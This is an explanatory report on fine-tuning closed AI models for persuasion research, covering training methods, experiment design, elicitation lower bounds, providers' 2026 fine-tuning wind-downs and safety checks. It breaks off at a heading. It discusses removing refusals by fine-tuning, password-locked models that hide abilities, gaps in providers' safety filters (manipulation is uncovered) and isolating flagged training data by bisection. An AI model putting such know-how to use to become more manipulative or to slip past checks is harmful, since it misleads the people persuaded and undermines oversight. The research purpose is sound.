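# Fine-tuning closed AI models, and what limited access does to research on persuasion

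## What fine-tuning changes and how persuasion is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that has already learned to produce language. Developers use it to give a model a tone, a skill or a set of limits. Researchers also use it to find out what a model can do once trained for a particular task. In persuasion research, that task is changing what people think by talking with them in text. To find out how persuasive a model could become, researchers would ideally train it to persuade and then test it on people, but usually only the developer can train the most capable commercial models this way.

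### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very large network of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that holds a broad range of information. Post-training then refines the base model, using less computation but a good deal of human labour. Fine-tuning is part of post-training and changes the weights, whereas a prompt, the text that a user gives the model, does not.

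Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, and run or train it on their own machines. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count any model with downloadable weights as open-weight, even if its developer publishes neither the training data nor the training code, which is why "open source" is usually the wrong name for it.

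The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and everyone else reaches the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer sets the terms and can withdraw a version, after which nobody can repeat a study that used it. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed 137 papers that used closed models and found that the researchers did little with them beyond prompting. Hosted fine-tuning allows more than prompting without releasing the weights. A customer uploads data, the provider trains a version of the closed model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result. Access to such services is limited and can end. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users, according to a notice on its documentation page *Direct preference optimization*.

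### Three ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate. The trainer supplies prompts $x$ with example replies $y$, and the procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next piece of the example reply, given everything before it. The loss falls as the example becomes more probable. For persuasion, a suitable example is a dialogue that changed somebody's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations for this purpose. Imitation is indiscriminate, though. The model learns the whole dialogue, including whatever in it did no persuading.

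Preference optimisation adds a comparison. The trainer supplies two replies to the same prompt, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and the training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, built such pairs from an existing set of arguments that people had read and responded to. They scored each argument by the reader's final rating minus the initial one, then paired arguments for the same claim whose scores differed by more than 2. Write $r(y)$ for the probability that the model now gives to a reply $y$, divided by the probability it gave to the same reply before this stage of training. A value above 1 means that training has made the reply more likely. Their method works on the quantity

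$$h = \log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)},$$

which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the stronger argument. The loss is the squared distance between $h$ and a fixed target, which keeps the training from pushing the two replies apart without limit.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own replies instead of copying examples, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The obvious score for persuasion is opinion change, so a reply that moves a reader from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale scores 12. But each score then requires a conversation with a person. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how far a reply will move someone, can score replies without a new conversation each time. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations, although they used it to choose among candidate replies and not to change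 the persuading model's weights. In its customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI recommends the method for unambiguous tasks on which qualified experts, working separately, would reach the same answer. Predicting which of two arguments will move a stranger may not be such a task, even though researchers can measure the outcome afterwards.

### The standard experiment

The studies discussed here measure people's opinions before and after an attempt to persuade them, because people can call an argument convincing without changing their opinion. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, British adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a condition. Those in the main treatment talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations averaged seven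 turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

A control group goes through the same steps without the persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a quarter of the participants talked with the chatbot about travel. Control groups are needed because ratings can drift without any argument. Some people reconsider when asked a question a second time, others answer carelessly, and a few may guess what the researcher hopes to see. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the drift should be the same in both. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

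Suppose 1,000 people, split evenly into a control group and a treatment group, rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre", and both groups average 50. After the conversations, the control group averages 52 and the treatment group averages 60. The treatment group moved 10 points but would have moved 2 points anyway, so the persuasive effect is 8 pp.

The precision of the hypothetical 8 pp estimate depends on how much people's attitudes vary. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, starting attitudes averaged about 50 with a standard deviation of about 25. With that spread and 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.9 to 11.1 pp. Researchers narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's first rating. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8 (an assumption for illustration),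 the unexplained standard deviation falls from 25 to 15 and the interval narrows to roughly 6.1 to 9.9 pp.

That is enough to show that a model persuades, but not to compare two versions of a model that differ by 1 pp. On the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 3,500 people per group. Evaluating persuasion training often means detecting differences of about this size, so small studies will miss real gains.

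Results from different studies are also hard to compare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only seven studies, which measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour on scales of 5, 7 or 101 points. Results also depend on format and timing. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message. When they contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. An effect given in percentage points therefore needs to be reported with its outcome, scale, format and timing.

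### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The standard experiment directly measures how persuasive the model is as sold, for the version, instructions and participants tested. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 pp and the August 2024 version had one of 8.62 pp, although the researchers believed the two were equal in size and differed only in the developer's post-training. A result for "GPT-4o" is therefore close to meaningless without the version's date.

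A model may be able to argue for a given claim but refuse to do it, so compliance has to be measured separately from capability. Dalmiere and colleagues used a small Llama model that had already been modified to refuse less often. When told to make a text more persuasive, it still gave answers such as "I can't help with this kind of request," and they had to train it on conspiracy websites before it would cooperate. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives an example from chemistry. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both scored 70 to 75% on questions that probe dangerous knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Someone who looked only at compliance would have thought o1 was much less capable than GPT-4o.

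How persuasive a model could be made depends on who is trying and what they use. Elicitation is the usual term for using prompts, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind sets the standard for elicitation at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, including fine-tuning. It also concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so it is unclear exactly when testers should stop.

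The invented experiment shows what happens when these questions are not kept separate. Suppose the model argued for the road charge in only 80% of its conversations, and refused in the other 20%, which moved nobody beyond the usual drift. The 8 pp average then comes from conversations with an average effect of 10 pp. A third group of 500 talks to a version that has had persuasion training and always argues its side. This group ends at 65, an effect of 13 pp. Training has added 5 pp, but 2 of them come from ending the refusals and only 3 from better persuasion. Reporting only the 5 pp would overstate how much the model had learned about persuading people.

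### Why a weak test gives only a lower bound

Let $E(e)$ be the persuasive effect of a model when someone applies elicitation method $e$, and let $A$ be the set of methods within reach of a particular actor. The most that this actor could get out of the model is

$$P = \max_{e \in A} E(e).$$

A tester who tries only some of those methods, a subset $T$ of $A$, finds the maximum over $T$, which cannot be larger than $P$. The result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because the model might do better with a method the tester never tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument for capability tests in general, and its best example comes from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory errors in a benchmark. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited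 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

For persuasion, the known differences are smaller but in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with an instruction to supply facts and evidence, and the average effect rose from 8.34 to 10.60 pp. A tester who tried only the plain instruction would have missed a gain of more than 2 pp from changing the prompt alone. Their most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and other methods reached 15.9 pp. Even this is a lower bound on how persuasive the models can be, since many of the closed models in the study could not be given supervised fine-tuning.

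Prompting can also miss an ability altogether. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the poor programming answers of a much weaker one. The model then programmed badly when given ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations restored most of its original skill. The researchers had hidden this ability deliberately, and it concerned code, so the experiment shows that prompting can miss an ability but not that it misses persuasive ability in closed models.

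The inequality holds for true effects, but experiments yield only estimates. If a tester tries ten prompts and reports the highest estimate, that estimate is probably inflated by luck. Testing the winning prompt again on new participants corrects for this. The bound also applies only to the experiment's setting. Paid participants who give a chatbot nine minutes of attention may be easier to persuade than voters with other things to do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly warns that evaluations may err in either direction.

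A lower bound may be close to the true value. In the 2025 study, using a reward model to pick replies added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-weight models, but on average only 0.63 points to that of models a commercial developer had already post-trained. The commercial models may have had less left to gain, or direct training might improve them more than picking replies does. These explanations are hard to tell apart without access to the weights.

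The size of the gap matters because other people may have the access that the tester lacks. The developer can use every method described above, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training on whether users were convinced can raise persuasive effects. A customer can use some of these methods where the provider sells hosted fine-tuning. Someone who steals the weights can use all of them, given the chips and the expertise, and the model's refusals would be little protection because fine-tuning removes them easily. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. They accept that tests could in principle settle the risk of misuse if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out what a model can do. An outside researcher who can only prompt the model is worse placed to do this than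 an attacker who can train it.

For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an analysis of the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had already done this at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before the company released the weights of its gpt-oss model, they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested the result, but they did not do the same for persuasion.

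## Checking which closed models can be fine-tuned

Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only through a service sold by its developer or by a cloud company that resells the model. In December 2026, a research group that has never used such a service has few options. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, and in January 2027 it will stop fine-tuning models for existing customers too. Microsoft still fine-tunes some of OpenAI's older models, mainly for existing customers. Paid services for fine-tuning Google's and Anthropic's models were available in May 2026, but their current terms are unconfirmed.

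### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI once let customers fine-tune a model close to its best. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on 20 August 2024, two weeks after releasing the trainable version. It later added the GPT-4.1 family, and it added o4-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, for reinforcement fine-tuning. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes reinforcement fine-tuning as a tool for specialised fields such as law and finance.

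OpenAI began withdrawing fine-tuning in 2026 and lists the dates on its deprecations page. Since 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to create training jobs. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. This would have excluded a university group that fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2024 and stopped using the model after publishing its paper. The remaining customers lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027, though it is not quite clear whether they can still create them on that day. The email to customers, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, allows jobs "through" 6 January, while the deprecations page says that they end "on this date", so 5 January is the safer deadline.

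On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions follow the schedule of the model they started from. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. A study planned around the six-month minimum could therefore have lost its model halfway through.

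A model trained on the last possible day would therefore run for about eight days. OpenAI says training takes several minutes or hours. On the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 1 percentage point gain also takes about 3,500 participants per group, and all their conversations would have to fit into the remaining time. The model without fine-tuning, which is needed for comparison, becomes unavailable on the same day as the trained one. Researchers could still survey participants a month later to see how much of the effect remained, but nobody could repeat the experiment.

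Every base model that OpenAI has opened to public fine-tuning will apparently be shut down by the end of 14 January. The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with their fine-tuned versions. By November these models were no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having been shut down on schedule. The loss of o4-mini matters most for persuasion research, because it was the only model on OpenAI's public platform that customers could fine-tune with reinforcement learning. Since then, existing customers have been able to use only supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

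OpenAI may have stopped offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o before the wind-down began. In February 2026, Microsoft expected that from April it would be the only company still offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In May, a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that supervised fine-tuning was open only for GPT-4.1 variants. Neither claim comes from OpenAI, so an eligible organisation should check whether it can still fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI before planning a study around it. GPT-4.1 is more likely to be available.

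OpenAI never opened the GPT-5 family to training on its public platform. The GPT-6 family arrived after the wind-down had started, and Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would add no new models during that period. The deprecations page can mislead because it recommends a replacement for each retiring model, including GPT-6 Luna for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The recommendation is about which model to call, and it does not mean that GPT-6 Luna can be trained.

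OpenAI says that "in some cases" developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, which is computing power reserved for a single customer. The company asks those interested to contact its sales team and does not publish a price. It does not say whether the offer includes fine-tuned versions, and it does not promise new training jobs. The offer could still let a persuasion study keep its comparison model, which has not been fine-tuned.

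### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft sells many of the same models through its Foundry service but retires them on its own schedule. It was due to retire the base versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in October 2026, before OpenAI retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let existing customers keep training these models until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training was to end when the base model retired.

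An eligible customer therefore gains about nine months over OpenAI's schedule and keeps two options that OpenAI has closed, GPT-4.1 nano and reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. But because the base models retire early, a researcher could run a GPT-4o trained for persuasion in the summer of 2027 and have no ordinary GPT-4o to compare it with. One solution is to train a second copy on ten neutral examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets ten as the minimum per job and warns that so few hardly influence the replies. The second copy should behave much like the original, though a careful team would test that while the original is still available somewhere.

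For models it is phasing out, Microsoft decides who counts as an existing customer by subscription, the account under which it bills a customer. The subscription must have deployed that specific version of the model before, and a new subscription does not inherit this status from others in the same organisation. Microsoft may apply a stricter test to training. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, told newcomers to become "a fine-tuning customer" by the end of March, which suggests that having merely run the model may not be enough.

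The same post shows that such dates can move by months. As of February, existing customers could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026. By June, that date had moved to 1 April 2027, and the end date for running trained versions had also been postponed by six months. Microsoft may have since postponed the October retirements, in which case new customers might still be able to start fine-tuning.

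Microsoft also offers the only documented way to train a GPT-5 model. It announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 at its Ignite conference in 2025, including training in which the model uses tools while it reasons. For months only invited customers could try it. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) moved it to what it calls gated general availability. The service comes with ordinary commercial guarantees, but Microsoft has to approve each customer's request for access.

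Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuned models does not list GPT-5 separately. Under its general rule, training ends no earlier than the base model is retired, which for GPT-5 means no earlier than 6 February 2027. OpenAI was due to shut down the same model on 11 December 2026. Microsoft also offers fewer training methods for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1, leaving out supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

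### Google, Anthropic and the other developers

For most other developers, the best evidence is older. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how eight developers handle their model weights and which sell fine-tuning.

Of the companies with closed flagships, Google offered the most access to fine-tuning. Through Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, customers could apply supervised fine-tuning to five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute treated as Google's flagship. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered Gemini fine-tuning, but didn't specify which models. Google has released newer generations since the comparison, and it is unconfirmed whether customers can fine-tune any of them as of December 2026. A group planning a study should check this first, because a positive answer would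 change the overall picture more than any other entry in the table below.

Anthropic offered much less. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, could apply supervised fine-tuning to Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, released in March 2024. Sawers reported that this option was also still available in May 2026. By then Anthropic had much newer models. Microsoft's June catalogue included Claude Opus 4.7 and a restricted preview of Claude Mythos, but Microsoft does not list either among the models it fine-tunes.

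The current training terms for Amazon's own Nova models and for Cohere's models are unconfirmed. Microsoft sells Cohere's Command A and several of xAI's Grok models but doesn't offer training for any of them, so a closed model's presence in a cloud catalogue is little evidence that customers can train it. The Future of Life Institute recorded that xAI protects the weights of its current flagship and has publicly released Grok 1, an early model, but did not record a fine-tuning service.

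Microsoft's list of models that support supervised fine-tuning includes Mistral Large (the November 2024 version), Mistral Nemo and Ministral-3B. The newer Mistral Large 3 is in Microsoft's catalogue but not on that list. Mistral's own terms are unconfirmed.

Meta differed in late 2025 because its flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, was open-weight. Llama is therefore useful as a stand-in model, but the terms for fine-tuning the models Meta has released since are unconfirmed.

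### How far the trainable models lag behind

A list of trainable models means little without some idea of how far they are from the strongest ones. The simplest measure is time. If $t_S$ is the release date of a provider's strongest model and $t_T$ that of the best model a customer can train, the lag is

$$\Delta t = t_S - t_T.$$

We treat GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September 2026, as the company's strongest model. The trainable version of GPT-4o dates from 6 August 2024, so it lags by about 25 months. GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025) lags by nearly 17 months, and GPT-5 (7 August 2025) by about 13. In August 2024, the lag was close to zero.

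Dates are easy to find but they mislead when models differ in size. GPT-4.1 nano is eight months newer than GPT-4o, and it is the smallest member of its family. A measure of ability avoids this. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which allows comparisons between models that were not all given the same tests. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so only differences carry information:

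$$\Delta_{\text{ECI}} = \text{ECI}_S - \text{ECI}_T.$$

Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. A team that gets approval to fine-tune GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud, rather than fine-tuning GPT-4o, closes a little over half of the 38.2-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, leaving 17 points.

OpenAI's recommended replacements support the same conclusion. It recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers of both GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, and the higher-tier GPT-6.1 Sol to customers of the full GPT-5. The company now regards GPT-4o, its 2024 flagship, as comparable to the bottom of its current range.

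Neither measure shows how much the models differ in persuasive ability. The ECI summarises benchmark performance, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect can differ even between two versions of GPT-4o. The 38-point gap is a reason not to treat a result for a trained GPT-4o as a result for GPT-6 Astra, but it can't be used to correct the estimate. The developer may also have stronger unreleased models, in which case the full gap is larger than any public figure.

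In the table, "unconfirmed" marks terms with no current documentation from the provider. The Microsoft dates are as of June 2026.

| Provider and model | Training methods | Who is eligible | End date | Distance from the provider's strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | SFT, preference optimisation | Existing customers with recent use | New jobs end 6 January 2027; trained models stop 14 January | Nearly 17 months |
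| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | New jobs unconfirmed | Existing customers with recent use, if at all | Trained models stop 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o: 25 months, 38.2 ECI points |
| OpenAI: o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano | None now (formerly reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, SFT for nano) | Nobody | 23 October 2026 | Does not apply |
| Microsoft: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | SFT, preference optimisation | Existing customers | Training: April 2027 at the earliest; trained models stop October 2027 | 17 to 25 months behind OpenAI's strongest |
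| Microsoft: GPT-4o mini | SFT | Existing customers | Same as GPT-4o | More than 2 years |
| Microsoft: o4-mini | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Existing customers | Training: 16 April 2027 at the earliest; trained models stop 16 October 2027 | Nearly 17 months |
| Microsoft: GPT-5 | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Customers whom Microsoft approves | Training: 6 February 2027 at the earliest | 13 months, 17 ECI points |
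| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite | SFT | Vertex AI customers (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | None in late 2025; now at least one generation |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku | SFT, through Amazon Bedrock | Bedrock customers (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | More than 2 years |
| Mistral: Mistral Large (November 2024), Mistral Nemo, Ministral-3B | SFT, through Microsoft | Microsoft customers (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | At least one generation |
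| Amazon: Nova | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Cohere: Command models | Unconfirmed; none through Microsoft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI: Grok | No service known | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | Any, on one's own machines | Anyone | None | None in late 2025; unconfirmed for newer models |

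### The reasons providers give

OpenAI explained the decision to its customers in an email, which Sawers quotes. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster than training, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Only a year earlier, OpenAI's advice to businesses had compared a standard model to an off-the-rack suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one.

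This is plausible as a description of the market. Sawers cites Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who thinks that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss, of the software company Arize, thinks a few specialised firms are training models more than ever on their own hardware while everyone else has stopped. Sawers published the article with Tessl, a company that sells tools for managing AI systems without retraining them, so the selection of sources may favour that view. Microsoft gave a different impression in February, when it justified extending GPT-4o training by citing hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Although that was a sales announcement, Microsoft is unlikely to have extended a service that nobody used.

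Some customers suspect other motives. On OpenAI's forum, one guessed that the company wanted to save money, and another guessed that it was short of computing power. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation.

OpenAI gives separate reasons for retiring the base models. It cited declining use, reliability and a simpler choice for developers in earlier rounds of shutdowns, and says in general that it retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. The email, as quoted, includes nothing about the risks of letting outsiders train a model, although there is also a safety case for restricting access.

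OpenAI's argument is weak when applied to persuasion research. A business that wants its invoices in a fixed format does not care whether a prompt or a training run produced them, but researchers measuring how much training increases a model's persuasiveness cannot replace the training with a prompt. These researchers are presumably a tiny part of the customer base, and the wind-down includes no exception for them.

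### What a training run requires

A group can use hosted fine-tuning only if the provider offers the model for training, the group's organisation is eligible, and the provider accepts the training data. The group needs to check all three before planning an experiment.

In December 2026, OpenAI still offers GPT-4.1 for training, but a university laboratory that has never fine-tuned a model has been ineligible since May. To train it on Microsoft's cloud, the laboratory would need a subscription that already counts as an existing customer. It could instead ask Microsoft for access to GPT-5, for which prior use is not the stated requirement, and wait for a decision. A company with a GPT-4.1 model in daily use at OpenAI is eligible but has only a few weeks left to train.

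Researchers should check the exact model version, account and training method, in writing and with a date, because providers have changed their schedules several times within 2026. A general statement that a company "supports fine-tuning" may refer to a small model from 2024, or to a method that does not suit the study.

The hardest thing to establish in advance is whether the provider will accept the data. Providers screen uploads, and they might reject a file of dialogues selected for having changed people's political opinions.

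## Getting a persuasion study through a provider's fine-tuning service

A persuasion study has to pass the automated checks that a provider runs during a training job and comply with the usage policy, which covers everything the researchers do with the model. Microsoft's documented checks screen for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, so a file of dialogues that changed people's opinions may well pass them. Whether a study complies with the usage policies is harder to judge, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have rules relevant to persuasion and none gives researchers a firm exemption.

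A research group whose Microsoft subscription still qualifies for training GPT-4.1 might want to run supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 persuasive dialogues, about as many as Hackenburg and colleagues collected.

### From the data file to the training job

The group has full control over the training file. It writes each dialogue as one record, with the instruction to the model first and the messages after it in order. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* advises customers to start with 100 examples, to put quality before quantity, and to use inputs that resemble those the model will receive later. In a persuasion study, the instruction in the file should therefore match the one in the experiment.

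A dialogue's quality is difficult to judge because one person's opinion change is a noisy measurement. Someone who moved 30 points may have misread the scale the first time. A group that keeps only the dialogues with the largest changes will keep many where the change was due to chance, and the model will learn to imitate those too.

The dialogues also contain the political opinions of real people. Microsoft warns that its global training option may copy training data and the resulting weights to another region. Customers who cannot accept this can choose regional training, which Microsoft has offered in two US regions and in Sweden.

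Microsoft checks the training file before training starts. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the job fails if the software finds violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, or self-harm above a set severity. The customer then learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing. The document covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and the procedure probably applies to GPT-4.1 as well, but that is unconfirmed.

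A polite dialogue that talks someone out of supporting a road charge should pass such a check. A dialogue is more likely to fail because of its topic than because it is persuasive. Arguments about assisted dying mention suicide, and arguments about immigration or war may repeat hateful or violent language. Microsoft's sample error message lists the categories but doesn't identify the dialogues. If a single dialogue were responsible, the group could find it in at most 14 rounds by repeatedly halving the file and resubmitting. If many were responsible, the group would probably have to drop whole topics, and the model would then be trained on a different mix of issues than the one the group planned to test.

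Customers on OpenAI's forum have reported less predictable failures. One had a job blocked for an "unsafe training file", another had a reinforcement fine-tuning job on maths problems stopped for safety reasons, and a third had a model fail a safety test that it had passed before with the same data. The reports don't include a confirmed cause, but they are a good reason to run the fine-tuning job before booking participants.

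If the file passes, the group sets up the training. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference for its programming interface, lists three settings for a supervised job. The number of epochs is how many times the training goes through the file. The batch size is how many dialogues the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, so with batches of 30, three epochs over 9,000 dialogues make 900 adjustments. The learning-rate multiplier scales each adjustment up or down from a base value that OpenAI chooses. Preference optimisation adds a setting, beta, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and reinforcement fine-tuning adds the grader.

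While the job runs, the customer can follow its events, pause it or cancel it, and OpenAI saves checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model from partway through. A Microsoft (2026) walkthrough on training GPT-4.1 to summarise medical papers shows the training loss as a curve. Researchers can't tell from a falling loss whether the model is getting more persuasive, so they need an experiment with people to find out. Comparing three checkpoints at 3,500 participants each would take 10,500 people, so most groups will have to pick one checkpoint by its loss, without knowing whether another would be more persuasive.

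The customer never sees the model's weights or the gradients, the calculated directions in which training moves each weight. The customer also cannot start from the model as it was before the developer's post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that post-training can change persuasive effect by several points.

Even the training method may be partly hidden. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the tuned model uses

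$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much narrower tables. A square $W$ with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. The width (here 16) is called the rank, and it limits how much the training can change. OpenAI's settings include no rank, and they don't show whether the company trains all the weights or a small addition like this one.

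This matters most when training appears to fail. If the tuned GPT-4.1 is no more persuasive than the ordinary one, the model may have had nothing left to gain, the addition may have been too small, or the base learning rate may have suited short business texts better than long dialogues. A group that trains an open-weight model can test these explanations by changing the training setup, but a customer of a hosted service can change only parts of it.

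### The cost of training on 9,000 dialogues

For supervised fine-tuning, the usual charge is the number of tokens in the file multiplied by the number of epochs and the price per token:

$$C = n \cdot \ell \cdot E \cdot p,$$

with $n$ dialogues of average length $\ell$, $E$ epochs and price $p$. The conversations in the 2025 study averaged seven turns. Assume 50 tokens for each message from the participant, 250 for each reply and 400 for the instruction. A dialogue then has $7 \times 300 + 400 = 2{,}500$ tokens, and 9,000 of them have 22.5 million. Three epochs make 67.5 million.

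In 2024, OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o. At that price the job costs about $1,690, or about $560 for a single epoch. The current prices for GPT-4.1 at OpenAI and Microsoft are unconfirmed, but the cost is proportional to the price, so a group can recalculate it with the price listed in its own account.

Running the tuned model is cheaper still. A seven-turn conversation uses 1,750 output tokens and 9,450 input tokens, because the model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. OpenAI's 2024 prices for a tuned GPT-4o were $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a conversation costs about 6 cents and 3,500 of them cost a little over $200, before any hosting charge. Paying 7,000 participants $3 each costs $21,000, so the price of computing is not what keeps most academics from running this experiment.

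### The safety test and the tuned model

Before the customer can use the trained model, Microsoft's software simulates conversations with it and measures how often its replies are harmful, in the same four categories as before. If the rate is too high in any category, Microsoft withholds the model, names the categories it failed and does not charge for the training. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft keeps only the decision on whether the model may be used. A group whose model fails therefore can't look up which replies caused the failure.

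Microsoft mentions manipulation as one of the risks of fine-tuned models, but none of the four categories covers it. A model could become far more persuasive and still pass, as long as it didn't produce the kinds of content those categories cover.

A model trained to persuade might also fail a provider's test for refusals, because learning to argue whichever side it is given may make it refuse less often in general. OpenAI appears to run such a test. In March 2026, a customer reported on OpenAI's forum that a GPT-4.1 mini job had failed during an evaluation named "refusals_v3", although the message gave the cause as an internal error. If a provider withholds models that refuse too little, researchers can measure only the remaining versions, which may not include the most persuasive one.

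Microsoft gives customers exclusive use of the models they fine-tune through its serverless interface, where they pay by usage and don't manage any machines. Customers can delete a tuned model but not download it. A content filter may also screen the conversations. If it blocks a reply during an experiment, the participant gets an error message instead of an argument, so researchers should log every block and count it separately from the model's own refusals.

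### What the usage policies allow

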